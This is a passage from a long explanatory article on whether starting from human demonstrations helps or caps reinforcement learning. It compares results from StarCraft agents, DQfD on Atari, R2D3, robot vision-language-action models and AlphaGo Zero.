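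Removing the penalty late in training would test its effect with less compute than training a second AlphaStar from scratch. If the agent's ratings then rose and stayed higher against a wide range of opponents, the penalty had been limiting it. A fall in ratings would suggest that the agent still needed the penalty. This wouldn't test for any lasting effects of the warm start.

### The same recipe with less computation

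Two later projects repeated most of AlphaStar's method with far less computation, and they suggest that human data is not sufficient by itself. *TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) trained a Zerg agent on 309,571 human games, then set up a small version of AlphaStar's league. The system generated new experience at 1/73 of AlphaStar's speed and learned from it at 1/30. It kept the warm start, the penalty and the rewards for following human strategies, but in several repetitions the main agent still settled within a few days on one of two early attacks.

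Han and colleagues suspected that the agents had explored too little, and part of their solution was to add more human knowledge. They trained separate starting policies on six subsets of the human games, each featuring a particular unit or strategy, and wrote rules for a few critical decisions, such as which unit to build against which threat. They also changed how the league trained its exploiters. After 57 days, the resulting agent won 35 of 36 games against four expert players, two of them Grandmasters. The narrowing that DeepMind says human data helps to prevent can therefore happen even when human data is used in all the ways AlphaStar used it.

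The second project had more success with AlphaStar's basic approach. *SCC* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2021) describes StarCraft Commander (SCC), an agent that plays Terran. It also began with imitation and kept a standing penalty and rewards for following human strategies, but it used no hand-written rules. After 58 days of training, its longest-trained main agent was rated more than 1,500 Elo points above the imitation policy. SCC beat two professional champions 2–0 each in a live event, though only in Terran against Terran games on a single map.

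SCC's learner processed about 800 steps per second for each agent, so 58 days of training is about 4 billion steps. That is less than half as many as in AlphaStar's ablation, where the agent without human data couldn't match the Very Easy bot. The systems differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but SCC shows how much an agent that starts from human data can learn in a few billion steps.

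AlphaStar also didn't need many human games to learn to imitate reasonably well. In one comparison, policies trained on 4,638, 15,579 and 105,034 games all reached a peak win rate slightly above 70% against the Elite bot. Restricting the data to stronger players raised the peak to about 85%. To get the most out of the full set, the developers had to use larger training batches and then train further on 3,458 games that strong players had won. The final imitation policy beat the Elite bot in about 97% of games.

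Wang and colleagues illustrate why the strategy rewards helped with the reaper rush, an early attack with fast raiding units that people often use. Exploiters with only the win-or-loss reward had great difficulty discovering such strategies and carrying them out well, so the developers rewarded some of them for following a human game plan. The main agent then practiced against these stronger exploiters and learned to defend itself, including against people. In this case, human data improved both SCC's training opponents and its own play.

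SCC also won a game with large numbers of Vikings, aircraft that can land and fight on the ground, and some players adopted the strategy after the match. The paper's abstract describes SCC's new strategies as unseen in human play, but the fuller account says that people seldom use this one. If so, the imitation policy may have given it a small probability that reinforcement learning could build on. The game is therefore good evidence that SCC could go beyond common human habits, but weak evidence that it could find a strategy with no human precedent. SCC's main agents all descend from the imitation policy, so their results can't show whether an agent without human data would have done better.

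### StarCraft without human replays

As of October 2026, no agent trained without human replays appears to have reached Grandmaster level in the full game. Later agents still use human replays. *Society of Mind Meets Real-Time Strategy* (2025), for instance, trains small language models to imitate human games and uses a larger model to coordinate them.

The most impressive results without replays come from programs written by coding agents, which are language models that write and test software. In *Compiled Agency*, Huang and Xiao (2026) gave these agents a description of StarCraft II, access to the game's basic controls and an empty file. Each agent had to write a program that could play by itself, and could test it in the game any number of times. Huang and Xiao then tested each finished program in 16 games on maps and starting conditions that the agent hadn't seen.

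OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote three programs to play against the strongest built-in opponent, which cheats. The programs played 16 games each and won 16, 5 and 12. Every program that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 wrote for this opponent lost all its games. Under different test conditions, SCC's imitation policy won at most 38% of its games against the top cheating opponent, and SCC won at least 96% after reinforcement learning.

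These programs show that recorded games aren't necessary for beating the built-in opponents. But they aren't examples of reinforcement learning from random weights, because the models that wrote them had already been trained on an enormous amount of human text, which probably includes StarCraft strategy guides and code for other StarCraft programs. Huang and Xiao also didn't test the programs against people, so their strength can't be compared with AlphaStar's Grandmaster rank.

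## Controlled experiments with demonstration-seeded Q-learning and robots

Experiments on Atari games and simulated robots need so little compute that researchers can repeat comparisons like the AlphaStar ablation over dozens of tasks. In Atari, human data gave an early lead in almost every game, but its effect on the final score varied widely.

### How DQfD learns from recordings

Q-learning estimates a value for each action in each situation: the total future reward the learner can expect if it takes that action and then acts as well as it can. After each step, the learner moves its estimate toward

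reward just received + γ × highest estimated value in the next situation

where γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In the lock with 20 choices, the first success raises the value of the last correct choice. That raises the value of the choice before it, and so on back to the start. The learner usually takes the action with the highest value and occasionally a random one. In a deep Q-network, a neural network estimates the values, in this case from the image on the screen.

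DQfD (Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations), the Atari program that Hester and colleagues built, makes 750,000 updates to its network using only human recordings before it plays a single game. Each update reduces the sum of four losses, which are measures of error:

- The one-step loss is the gap between an estimate and the target above.
- The ten-step loss uses the next ten actual rewards before it falls back on an estimate, so news of a reward travels back ten steps at once.
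- The margin loss pushes the value of the person's action above the values of the alternatives.
- The regularization loss penalizes large weights.

The program needs the margin loss because people try only a few of the possible actions. The network's values for all the other actions are guesses, and some are too high. The one-step target uses the highest value in the next situation, so it tends to pick out these overestimates and pass them back to earlier situations. Suppose the warehouse robot's network values a wrong exit from one junction at 90 points, when the best real route earns 60. The exit that leads to that junction will soon seem worth nearly 90 as well. If the robot were driving around, it would try the wrong exit, earn nothing and correct the estimate, but it can't do that while it is still learning from recordings.

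For each recorded situation, the margin loss is

highest value, over all actions, of (estimated value + margin) − estimated value of the person's action

The margin is 0 for the person's own action and 0.8 for every other action. If the network values the person's action at 5 and the best alternative at 4.6, the loss is 0.4. The loss falls to zero once the gap reaches 0.8. It keeps untested actions from being overvalued, but it also lowers the value of any alternative that is actually better. Because the loss applies to the recorded situations throughout training, it could in principle preserve a bad human habit in those situations.

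After this pre-training, DQfD starts to play and samples from both its own experience and the permanently stored recordings. It favors experiences where its estimates were furthest off and gives the recordings extra priority, so the share of recordings in its samples can change during training. In most games, that share settled at a nearly constant level, but in the hardest ones, such as Pitfall and Montezuma's Revenge, it kept rising. Hester and colleagues explain that the recordings become more useful as the program reaches new screens.

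"Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations" also tested parts of its method, DQfD, on Montezuma's Revenge and Q-Bert. Without the margin loss, DQfD started with much lower scores and improved more slowly. An older method that loaded the demonstrations into the replay buffer at the start but did not keep them there permanently also did worse than DQfD. In AlphaStar, too, most of the gain over imitation came from continuing to use human data after the warm start.

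### Early leads and final scores in 42 games

One person played each of 42 randomly selected Atari games 3 to 12 times, recording 5,574 to 75,472 steps per game. Hester and colleagues ran DQfD and a baseline without demonstrations four times on each game. DQfD scored higher during the first million steps in 41 of the 42 games, and the baseline took 83 million steps on average to catch up.

The final scores are much more even. The paper's appendix lists each program's average score over its best 3 million steps, and by this measure the baseline finished higher in 22 of the 42 games. DQfD led by more than 10% in 13 games, the baseline led by that much in 12, and the other 17 were closer.

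Hester and colleagues nevertheless write that the baseline never surpasses DQfD "in mean scores". This isn't true of most individual games, but it could be true if they averaged the raw scores of all the games, because DQfD's lead of about 617,000 points in Atlantis is larger than all the other gaps combined.

| Game | Person's best play | Imitation only | No demonstrations | DQfD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
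| Hero | 99,320 | 5,903 | 22,290 | 105,929 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 34,900 | 576 | 0.1 | 4,638 |
| Private Eye | 74,456 | 43,048 | 154 | 42,457 |
| Pitfall | 47,821 | 183 | 0 | 57 |
| Road Runner | 20,200 | 8,795 | 51,688 | 50,200 |
| Video Pinball | 32,420 | 10,656 | 101,340 | 19,123 |

In Road Runner, programs usually learn to exploit the scoring in a way that looks nothing like human play. DQfD led for the first 36 million steps, after which the two programs were about level, both at more than twice the person's best score. The demonstrations saved time and didn't prevent DQfD from far outscoring the person. But Road Runner also had the smallest set of recordings, so they were less likely to hold the program back.

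In Pitfall, where positive rewards are rare and penalties are common, DQfD kept its lead over the baseline. The baseline never scored above zero, and Hester and colleagues say that no earlier program had either. But DQfD's average of 57 points is far below the human demonstrator's 47,821, and lower than the score from imitation alone. In Private Eye, imitation alone did about as well as DQfD, so reinforcement learning added nothing measurable. Hero and Montezuma's Revenge are better evidence that imitation and reinforcement learning can achieve together what neither achieves alone.

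DQfD beat the person's best play in 14 games, and the baseline, which used no demonstrations, did so in 12, including 11 of the same games. Reinforcement learning therefore outplays this particular person in most of the 14 games with or without demonstrations, so DQfD's wins are weak evidence against a cap.

Video Pinball looks the most like a game where demonstrations capped learning. The baseline scored more than five times as much as DQfD, which stayed below the person's best score. But a weak demonstrator doesn't explain most of DQfD's defeats, because the person's best score beat both programs in eight of the 12 games that the baseline clearly won. And in Atlantis, DQfD reached 920,214, about three times the baseline's score, even though the person never scored more than 22,400. The baseline lacked DQfD's margin loss, regularization and training on recordings, so any of these may have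 held DQfD back in the games it lost.

The games where demonstrations help most are mostly those where random play almost never finds a reward. Better exploration can provide some of the same benefit. Hester and colleagues compared DQfD with an agent that had no demonstrations but earned a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. DQfD did better in four of the six sparse-reward games both had played. Later agents learned even the hardest Atari games without demonstrations.

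Human data may also speed up learning by teaching a network to interpret the screen. De la Cruz, Du and Taylor (2017), in *Pre-training Neural Networks with Human Demonstrations for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained networks on a few minutes of play by a non-expert and started reinforcement learning from those weights. When they discarded the output layer, which chooses the action, the program lost its early lead in Pong but took no longer to finish learning, so most of the speedup came from the layers that process the image.

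They also tried pre-training the network to imitate random play in Pong. It learned more slowly than with no pre-training but still seemed to reach about the same final performance, so useless demonstrations delayed learning without capping it, at least in this simple game. In Freeway, one of their two learning methods made little progress from random weights. Starting it with the pre-trained image layers didn't help, so learning to read the screen apparently doesn't solve an exploration problem.

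### R2D3 and the share of demonstrations

An Atari game varies little from one attempt to the next, so a program can do well by staying close to a recording. *Making Efficient Use of Demonstrations to Solve Hard Exploration Problems* (Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues, 2019) introduces eight tasks that prevent this, set in a three-dimensional world where features such as positions, colors and materials change on every attempt. In the task called Baseball, the agent has to find a bat, knock a ball off a pedestal, carry the ball to a sensor that opens a door, and collect an apple in the next room. The apple is usually the only reward, and reaching it can take hundreds of actions. Three people recorded a total of 100 demonstrations per task.

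The agent, R2D3, combines Q-learning with a network that retains information from earlier observations. It learns action values from the demonstrations as extra experience, with no imitation stage or margin loss. Overestimating an action's value presumably does less harm than in DQfD's pre-training, because R2D3 plays from the start of training and can correct the estimate when the action fails.

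Gulcehre and colleagues trained the agents for at least 10 billion steps per task. R2D3 learned six of the eight tasks and outscored the average demonstrator in four. The six include Wall Sensor Stack, which R2D3 learned in only one of five training runs. The same program without demonstrations never earned a positive reward on any task, and two methods designed to improve exploration failed on every task they were tested on. Demonstrations weren't sufficient either. Pure imitation learned none of the tasks, and neither did a version of R2D3 without memory, which Gulcehre and colleagues treat as equivalent to DQfD.

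The central finding is that R2D3 consistently did better when it trained on demonstrations less often, though it learned nothing without them. Each training batch contains 32 short sequences of play, and a setting called the demo ratio gives the probability that a sequence comes from a person. Gulcehre and colleagues tried four ratios on the six learnable tasks, with five runs each. A ratio of 1/256, or one human sequence in every eight batches on average, worked best on four tasks, and the choice of ratio made little difference on the other two.

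They suggest that larger shares may make the agent fit the recordings too closely and cope worse with new layouts. A hundred demonstrations can show only a small fraction of the possible layouts, while the agent's own attempts keep supplying new ones. The test counted how many runs ended with an agent that succeeded in at least 75% of its last 25 attempts. It therefore shows that relying heavily on human data made success less likely within the training budget, but not that it lowered the best achievable performance.

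Even a small share of demonstrations changed how R2D3 explored. After 500 million steps of Baseball, no agent had earned a reward in the 200 attempts the researchers examined, but the R2D3 agents were already picking up and raising the bat. The agents without demonstrations rarely touched it, and touched it less as training went on. By 4 billion steps, three of the five R2D3 agents earned the reward on almost every attempt, while the other two had trouble knocking the ball off the pedestal. In another task, which requires pushing a block of the right color into a hole, R2D3 learned to push blocks in before it learned that the color mattered. The demonstrations seem to have steered it toward useful objects, and it learned the rest from rewards.

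R2D3 also found a solution that no demonstrator had used. In Wall Sensor Stack, a door stays open only while an object touches a sensor on the wall. The demonstrators stacked two blocks so that one rested against the sensor, then walked through. Because of a bug in the environment, pressing a block against the sensor in a precise way kept the door open after the block was gone. R2D3 discovered this and scored higher than the demonstrators. When the researchers fixed the bug, R2D3 learned to stack the blocks.

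This is clear evidence that demonstrations of a single method don't always prevent a learner from finding another. But the new method was probably easy to reach from the old one, since the demonstrators were also bringing blocks to the sensor. The better ending of the lock is very different because it requires five unfamiliar choices in a row.

R2D3 initially failed at Throw Across, which requires the agent to throw an object over a gap. Only 54% of the human attempts had succeeded. After Gulcehre and colleagues collected another 30 demonstrations, every run solved the task. So the number of different demonstrations can matter even though R2D3 should train on them only rarely.

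### Robots that never succeed at the start

Recent robot experiments often begin with a vision-language-action model, a network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Developers train it on images, text and recordings of many robots, then fine-tune it on demonstrations of a particular task. In *SimpleVLA-RL*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) varied the number of these demonstrations before reinforcement learning. The robot received a reward of 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise. The averages below are for five simulated tasks, such as moving a can next to a pot.

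| Demonstrations per task | Success before reinforcement learning | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | 7.3% | 25.4% |
| 1,000 | 28.2% | 50.4% |

Without demonstrations, the model never completed a task, even though it had already trained on many other robot recordings. It therefore never received a reward to learn from.

A very low success rate causes a milder version of the same problem. The training method compares several attempts at the same scenario, so the model learns only from scenarios that produce both successes and failures. On a task of picking up two bottles, the model trained on 100 demonstrations started with a 1.2% success rate and the model trained on 1,000 started with 29.7%. If each model made eight attempts per scenario, and all scenarios were equally hard, the weaker model would have at least one success in about 9% of scenarios and the stronger one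 in about 94%. After reinforcement learning, the weaker model reached 4.3% and the stronger one 68.3%.

Li and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning achieves little when the initial success rate is below about 5%, but this does not always hold. In *OneDemo* (2026), which trains simulated robots starting from a single demonstration, one policy's success rate rose from 3.2% to 98.0% on a basketball task. The methods and tasks differ, so the minimum useful starting rate probably depends on both. Reinforcement learning has nothing to build on only when a policy never succeeds and gets no partial reward.

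Training in simulation can sometimes teach a robot a task it has never completed in reality. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), a model trained only by imitation never opened a real drawer, but it succeeded 35% of the time after training that included reinforcement learning in simulation. Li and colleagues saw a smaller gain, from 0% to 14%, when a real robot tried to pick up a bottle. The policies had presumably succeeded sometimes in the simulators, which would have given reinforcement learning something to reward.

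Developers can use more demonstrations for harder tasks, as *WoVR* (2026) does, so that each policy is good enough for reinforcement learning to begin. The number required also depends on the model. *How Many Demonstrations Does a VLA Need?* (2026) compares two related models that learn only by imitation. On a set of long tasks, the stronger one succeeded 63.5% of the time after 25 demonstrations, while the weaker one reached 49.8% after 100.

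### Does a larger head start last?

Li and colleagues also compared one demonstration per task with 50, using 40 simulated tasks from the LIBERO benchmark. Before reinforcement learning, models trained with one demonstration per task succeeded 48.9% of the time, and those trained with 50 succeeded 91.0% of the time. Afterwards, they reached 96.9% and 99.1%. The extra demonstrations raised the success rate by 42 percentage points before reinforcement learning but by only about 2 after it.

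That gap had to shrink, because no score can exceed 100%. On the five harder tasks, where neither model came close to the maximum, the advantage of 1,000 demonstrations over 100 grew slightly, from 21 points to 25. The experiment doesn't show whether longer training would have closed this gap. But in both comparisons, the model with more demonstrations finished ahead on average, so there's no sign that a larger set lowered the final result. This is consistent with the finding that too many passes through the same examples can hurt, since more demonstrations also bring more variety.

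Li and colleagues say that models trained by imitation settle on a few ways of doing a task because their demonstrations are so similar. They encouraged exploration by raising the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.6, which improved performance on the longest LIBERO tasks by about 15%. The narrow starting policy was therefore a handicap, but a simple change to the training could reduce it.

With this kind of exploration, the robot found a shortcut in the can task. In every demonstration, the robot arm grasped the can, lifted it and set it down by the pot. After reinforcement learning, the model pushed the can across the table instead. Both methods earned the same reward, so the training did not favor the demonstrated one. Like R2D3's use of the bug, this shows that a demonstrated method does not have to cap what reinforcement learning finds. The model's earlier training may have included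 other robots pushing objects, though, so the behavior was not necessarily new to it.

Li and colleagues left out the standing penalty. In their tests on the long LIBERO tasks, the version without the penalty did slightly better and trained about 10% faster. The penalty may have helped AlphaStar more because AlphaStar faced different opponents, while a robot can succeed at a fixed task with one reliable method.

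### Poor and partial demonstrations

The quality of a demonstration can matter a great deal for imitation but much less after reinforcement learning. *OneDemo* compares four demonstrations of the basketball task, all successful when recorded. The best and worst starting policies were 94.4 percentage points apart before reinforcement learning, and the gap afterwards was 14.4 points. The policy that started at 3.2% finished near the top, while one that started at 67.6% finished last, at 84.4%. On a box-closing task, however, the policy that started lowest also finished lowest. Initial success therefore does not reliably predict which demonstration will turn out best. These figures use each policy's best checkpoint, so the final results may be somewhat better than normal use would produce.

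A learner that uses rewards can also learn from recordings that mix good and bad behavior. *Solving Robotics Tasks with Prior Demonstration via Exploration-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a drawer-opening task in which half of the recorded data came from random actions. Plain imitation failed because it copied useless actions as well as useful ones. A method that also used the recorded rewards learned a good policy from the same data. After further reinforcement learning, the full system earned about as much reward with this data as with recordings of an expert with noise added to its actions.

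Demonstrations can help without reaching the goal. *Leveraging Human-In-The-Loop Demonstrations in Reinforcement Learning for Digital Twin-Driven Robot Flexibility* (2026) compares complete demonstrations with partial ones that stop short of the goal. An operator with little virtual-reality experience needed 230 attempts to record 10 complete demonstrations, because each had to finish within five seconds without hitting anything. Partial ones took fewer attempts and less time. With either set, the robots succeeded in 83% to 100% of their final tests on average. As in the theory of guide policies, a person can help by bringing the learner close enough to the goal to find it alone.

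Human help may affect only speed when a learner already has another source of useful knowledge. In *ReSkill* (2026), an AI agent writes a plan for a robot, watches it fail and revises it, without the usual kind of reinforcement learning. On two tasks with several stages, the agent first succeeded after 0.7 and 1.5 hours with one demonstration, and after 3.6 hours on both without one. The best results were similar across four tasks. With a demonstration, the agent solved one more of the eight test cases on two tasks and one fewer on the other two, differences that could easily be chance. The comparison also slightly favors the agent without a demonstration, because it sets one attempt with human help against the better of two without it.

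## Comparing whole systems: AlphaGo Zero and its human-initialized predecessors

People who argue that human data limits a system usually cite the board game Go. DeepMind's original AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves, then improved through reinforcement learning. McAllester (2017), in the lecture slides *AlphaGo*, puts its training data at 30 million positions from an online Go server. Silver (2016), in the paper that introduced AlphaGo, explains that training started with expert moves because they provide immediate feedback, which makes learning fast and efficient.

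AlphaGo Zero trained without human games. DeepMind compared it with three programs initialized from human games, but each also differed from AlphaGo Zero in other ways.

| Player | Use of human games | Other differences from AlphaGo Zero | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Lee | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | Older networks, handcrafted inputs, rollouts | 3,739 |
| Imitation player | Imitation only | No self-play training | Not in the tournament |
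| AlphaGo Master | Warm start | Handcrafted inputs, rollouts | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero (40 days) | None | | 5,185 |

Handcrafted inputs are features of the position that programmers chose to give the program in addition to the locations of the stones. Rollouts are fast simulated games that a program plays to the end to estimate who is winning.

### How AlphaGo Zero learns

AlphaGo Zero's network looks at the board and produces two outputs: a probability for each of the 362 possible moves, including a pass, and a prediction of who will win. Before each move in training, the program runs 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue. This procedure is called Monte Carlo tree search. At each point in a simulation, the program follows the move with the highest

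average predicted result after this move + c × P × √(visits to all moves here) ÷ (1 + visits to this move)

where P is the network's probability for the move and c controls how much the search explores. The second term favors moves that the network rates as likely but the search has rarely tried. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program updates the averages of all the moves that led there.

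Suppose the network gives one move a probability of 60% and another 5%, but the positions after the first move keep turning out badly and those after the second turn out well. The search gradually switches to the second move, which might end up with 1,200 of the 1,600 visits. Training then pushes the network's probability for that move from 5% toward 75%. The network's loss for each position is

(z − v)² − sum over all moves of (π × log p) + a small penalty on large weights

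where z is the actual result (+1 or −1), v is the predicted result, π is the share of visits the search gave a move, and p is the network's probability for it. A better network guides a better search, which produces better training targets, and the cycle repeats.

The search can take the place of the human expert because it plays much better than the network that guides it. When Silver and colleagues let the finished network choose moves without search, its Elo rating was 3,055, which is 2,130 points below the full program. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, also says the search adds around 2,000 Elo.

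### Why random play is enough to start

A random learner would wait billions of years for its first reward in the lock with 20 choices, but a random Go player facing a copy of itself wins about half its games. Every game has a winner, so every position comes with a result to learn from. Random players might go on placing stones almost indefinitely, so Silver and colleagues stopped each game after at most 722 moves and scored the board as it stood.

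Even with an untrained network, the search also gets some exact results, because some simulations near the end of a game reach finished positions, which the rules score exactly. The network learns to evaluate those late positions, and the search can then use the network's estimates to judge slightly earlier ones. After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero concentrated on capturing stones, as human beginners do. After 19 hours, it had learned the fundamentals of territory and of judging which groups of stones could survive.

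Silver and colleagues mention two earlier programs, NeuroGo and RLGO, that learned Go through self-play but reached only a weak amateur level. Both evaluated positions with much simpler methods, and neither repeatedly trained a deep network to match its own search, as AlphaGo Zero did.

### The 100–0 win over AlphaGo Lee

After 72 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, by 100 games to 0. AlphaGo Lee had trained for several months. Each side had two hours of thinking time, as in the match against Lee Sedol. AlphaGo Zero used 4 of Google's specialized AI chips and AlphaGo Lee used 48, so extra hardware during play doesn't explain the result.

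AlphaGo Zero's win over AlphaGo Lee is the project's most famous result, but much of the winning margin probably came from changes to the network. AlphaGo Lee used separate networks to choose moves and to predict the winner, while AlphaGo Zero combined them. AlphaGo Zero also used a residual network, which has shortcuts between layers that make very deep networks easier to train.

To measure the effect of these changes, Silver and colleagues trained four networks, one for each combination of old and new design, on the same 2 million self-play games. They report that the residual design added over 600 Elo points and combining the networks added around another 600. Both changes could also be used in a system trained on human games. The gains may not carry over exactly to AlphaGo Lee, which also used a different search and different training data, but they total roughly 1,200 points, and the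 gap between AlphaGo Lee and even the 40-day version of AlphaGo Zero is 1,446.

AlphaGo Master suggests the same thing. It had the new network and learning algorithm but started from human data, and its rating is 1,119 points above AlphaGo Lee's, which is more than three quarters of AlphaGo Zero's lead over AlphaGo Lee. In DeepMind's announcement of AlphaGo Zero, Silver and Hassabis (2017) attribute the program's strength to being "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". They also say that the change of algorithm is what made the system much more powerful, and AlphaGo Master had that algorithm too.

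### The same network, trained only to imitate

Silver and colleagues also trained a network with AlphaGo Zero's design to predict the moves in a collection of amateur games. It correctly predicted 60.4% of moves in games it hadn't seen, a record at the time. Combined with a search, it was stronger than AlphaGo Zero at first, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within 24 hours of training. The book *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) puts the eventual gap at more than 500 Elo points.

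This comparison controls for the network design, but it tests imitation alone, not a warm start.

The comparison does show that skill at predicting people is a poor measure of skill at Go. On professional games, the imitation network predicted 54.3% of moves and the three-day AlphaGo Zero network only 49.0%. But AlphaGo Zero predicted the winners of those games more accurately, with a mean squared error of 0.177 against 0.207. (One sentence in the paper says the opposite, but its table of results is clear.)

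However, the larger AlphaGo Zero network, which trained for 40 days, predicted 51.3% of the professional moves, slightly more than the three-day version, so the program didn't simply become less human as it improved. It had never seen a human game but agreed with professionals about half the time, which suggests that human play covers much of what a strong Go program needs.

Silver and colleagues conclude that learning without human data takes "just a few more hours" than imitation and reaches a much higher level. But it also takes far more computation. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its first three days, at about 0.4 seconds per move. If a game lasts 200 moves, playing the games one after another would take about 12 years, so DeepMind ran many at once. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017)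 describes a successor, AlphaZero, that used 5,000 chips to play its training games and only 64 to train the network. A developer who starts with recorded human games gets the first batch of training games without the computation needed to generate them.

### AlphaGo Master is the closest comparison

Of the three opponents, only AlphaGo Master combined human data with AlphaGo Zero's way of learning. Silver and colleagues say it had the same network architecture, reinforcement learning algorithm and search. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, it started by imitating human games and used AlphaGo Lee's handcrafted inputs and rollouts.

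AlphaGo Zero won their match by 89 games to 11, with two hours of thinking time per player. In a separate tournament at five seconds per move, the ratings were 5,185 and 4,858. The usual formula for converting a rating gap into an expected win rate is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

For a gap of 327 points, this gives a win rate of 87%, very close to the match result. The paper prints the formula with e in place of 10, which would give only 69%. But it also says that a 200-point lead means winning 75% of games, which fits the usual formula with 10.

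The lead is therefore real, but several things besides the human games could have produced it. Silver and colleagues describe two sizes of AlphaGo Zero network, with 20 and 40 residual blocks. The version that beat AlphaGo Master had 40 blocks and trained for 40 days on 29 million games. They don't report AlphaGo Master's network size or training time. The only published clue seems to be a footnote in which Silver, Hubert and colleagues write that AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero trained for 100 times as long as the 8 hours AlphaZero needed to pass AlphaGo Lee. That would be about 33 days. It suggests that AlphaGo Master's training wasn't drastically shorter than AlphaGo Zero's, but the figure is too rough to rule out a difference of a week or more, and it doesn't indicate the network size.

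The handcrafted inputs and rollouts also complicate the comparison. Silver and Hassabis say that dropping them helped AlphaGo Zero's performance. If so, they account for some of AlphaGo Master's deficit. In the original AlphaGo, the handcrafted inputs raised the accuracy of predicting human moves from 55.7% to 57.0%, but their effect could be different after long self-play training.

It is also somewhat unclear how directly AlphaGo Master learned from human data. Okun, reporting from a Go summit in China in May 2017, describes a talk in which David Silver, the project's lead researcher, said that AlphaGo Master had trained entirely on games its predecessors played against themselves. According to the paper published later that year, training began with supervised learning from human data. The paper is the better source, but if the talk describes most of AlphaGo Master's training, the human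 influence came largely through earlier programs that had already moved beyond human play.

The match shows that a Go program can become stronger without human games than a very similar program that started from them, but it doesn't settle whether AlphaGo Master itself would have been stronger without them. DeepMind reports one finished program of each type and no learning curve for AlphaGo Master, so we can't tell whether it had stopped improving. If starting from human games did cap AlphaGo Master, the cap was far above human level, because the program had beaten top professionals 60–0 in online games.

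There are also reasons to expect any cap in Go to be mild. AlphaGo Zero's algorithm has no standing penalty for departing from human play. During training, it also adds noise to the network's move probabilities at the start of each search, with the noise making up a quarter of the total. With 361 legal moves, this gives about two random moves per search a probability of at least 2.5%, however low the network's own probabilities for them. If all moves looked equally good, a 2.5% probability would give a move about 40 of the 1,600 simulations. The search therefore occasionally tries good moves that no human would play.

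But the noise affects only the first move of each search. Later moves in a simulation still follow the network's probabilities, so a plan that works only after several unusual moves could remain undiscovered, as the better ending of the lock did.

AlphaGo Zero's training provides a little evidence that playing a human sequence doesn't stop an algorithm from finding another. After 47 hours, its most common corner sequence was one that professionals also play, but it later switched to a previously unknown variation. However, AlphaGo Zero had discovered the professional sequence itself, and a habit copied from thousands of human games might be harder to lose. Starting from human games would also have taught it some things much sooner, such as ladders, which are long capturing sequences that human players learn early but AlphaGo Zero learned surprisingly late.

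### Looking for a cleaner test

*Neural Networks for Chess* raises, but does not answer, the key question of how a network would behave if it first learned from human games and then continued with reinforcement learning. No published AlphaZero-style experiment appears to have tested this with a matched pair of runs trained to a plateau.

Wang, Preuss and Plaat (2020), in *Warm-Start AlphaZero Self-Play Search Enhancements*, try to improve the early phase of self-play by supplementing the untrained network with older search techniques, such as rollouts. Most of these improved the baseline player in three small board games. Their warm start uses no human data, so the paper doesn't test the effect of demonstrations. It does show that better search can provide some of the early help that demonstrations might otherwise provide, as Uchendu and colleagues' theory would suggest.

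The most useful case is CrazyAra, a program for crazyhouse, a form of chess in which players can put captured pieces back on the board as their own. *Learning to play the Chess Variant Crazyhouse above World Champion Level* (2019) describes a version that learned only by imitating 569,537 human games. With search, it beat the 2017 world champion Justin Tan 4–1. Tan's rating was more than 400 points above the average player's in the training data. Five games is a small sample, but the result illustrates another way an imitator can surpass its sources. The network only has to produce reasonable candidate moves, and the search can identify which of them work.

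*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Crazyhouse* (Czech, 2019) took a network trained on human games and continued training it through self-play. After one million self-play games, which took 18 days on three graphics processors, the resulting program, CrazyAra, beat a version of the conventional chess program Stockfish by 61 wins to 36, with 3 draws. Training on human games and then running an AlphaZero-style cycle can therefore produce a very strong player with very little computing power. But Czech was testing whether a neural network could match Stockfish, and the result doesn't show how much of CrazyAra's strength came from the human games and how much from self-play.

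Czech also gives a reason why human games might improve the final result as well as the speed: they come from many different players, so a network is less likely to miss an important idea. A program that plays only itself can end up in a rock-paper-scissors cycle, where each new version learns to exploit the last one without becoming stronger overall. AlphaStar's developers built their league of opponents partly to address this. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaGo Zero's training progressed smoothly, so the danger seems to have been smaller in Go, at least with their method.

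The computing required is no longer a good reason to leave the question open. Czech compares two programs that learned Go in the style of AlphaZero. Facebook's ELF OpenGo used 2,000 graphics processors for about two weeks. KataGo used 27 for 19 days, less than a fiftieth of the processor-days, and became stronger, according to its developer. A matched pair of crazyhouse runs at Czech's scale would need three processors for about five weeks, although it might take much longer for both runs to level off.

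### From Go to an "era of experience"

Some researchers draw a much broader conclusion from these programs. In a 2025 paper, David Silver and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, called for an "Era of Experience". According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*, they want AI development to shift from training on human knowledge to systems that learn from the results of their own actions. These systems would keep learning for months or years and would use world models, which are simulations that predict the consequences of an action. Silver considers large language models fundamentally limited because they build on human knowledge.

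Silver left DeepMind to pursue this idea at a new company, Ineffable Intelligence, which aims to create an "endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge". It raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*). Three of the six new cofounders, Chris Apps, Wojciech Czarnecki and Junhyuk Oh, worked with Silver on AlphaStar, which did very badly in the ablation without human data. Oh led AlphaStar's reinforcement learning and will lead the same work at Ineffable. All three presumably know the limits of learning from scratch as well as anyone, so their decision to join suggests that they expect better methods to overcome those limits, though it isn't evidence that such methods exist yet.

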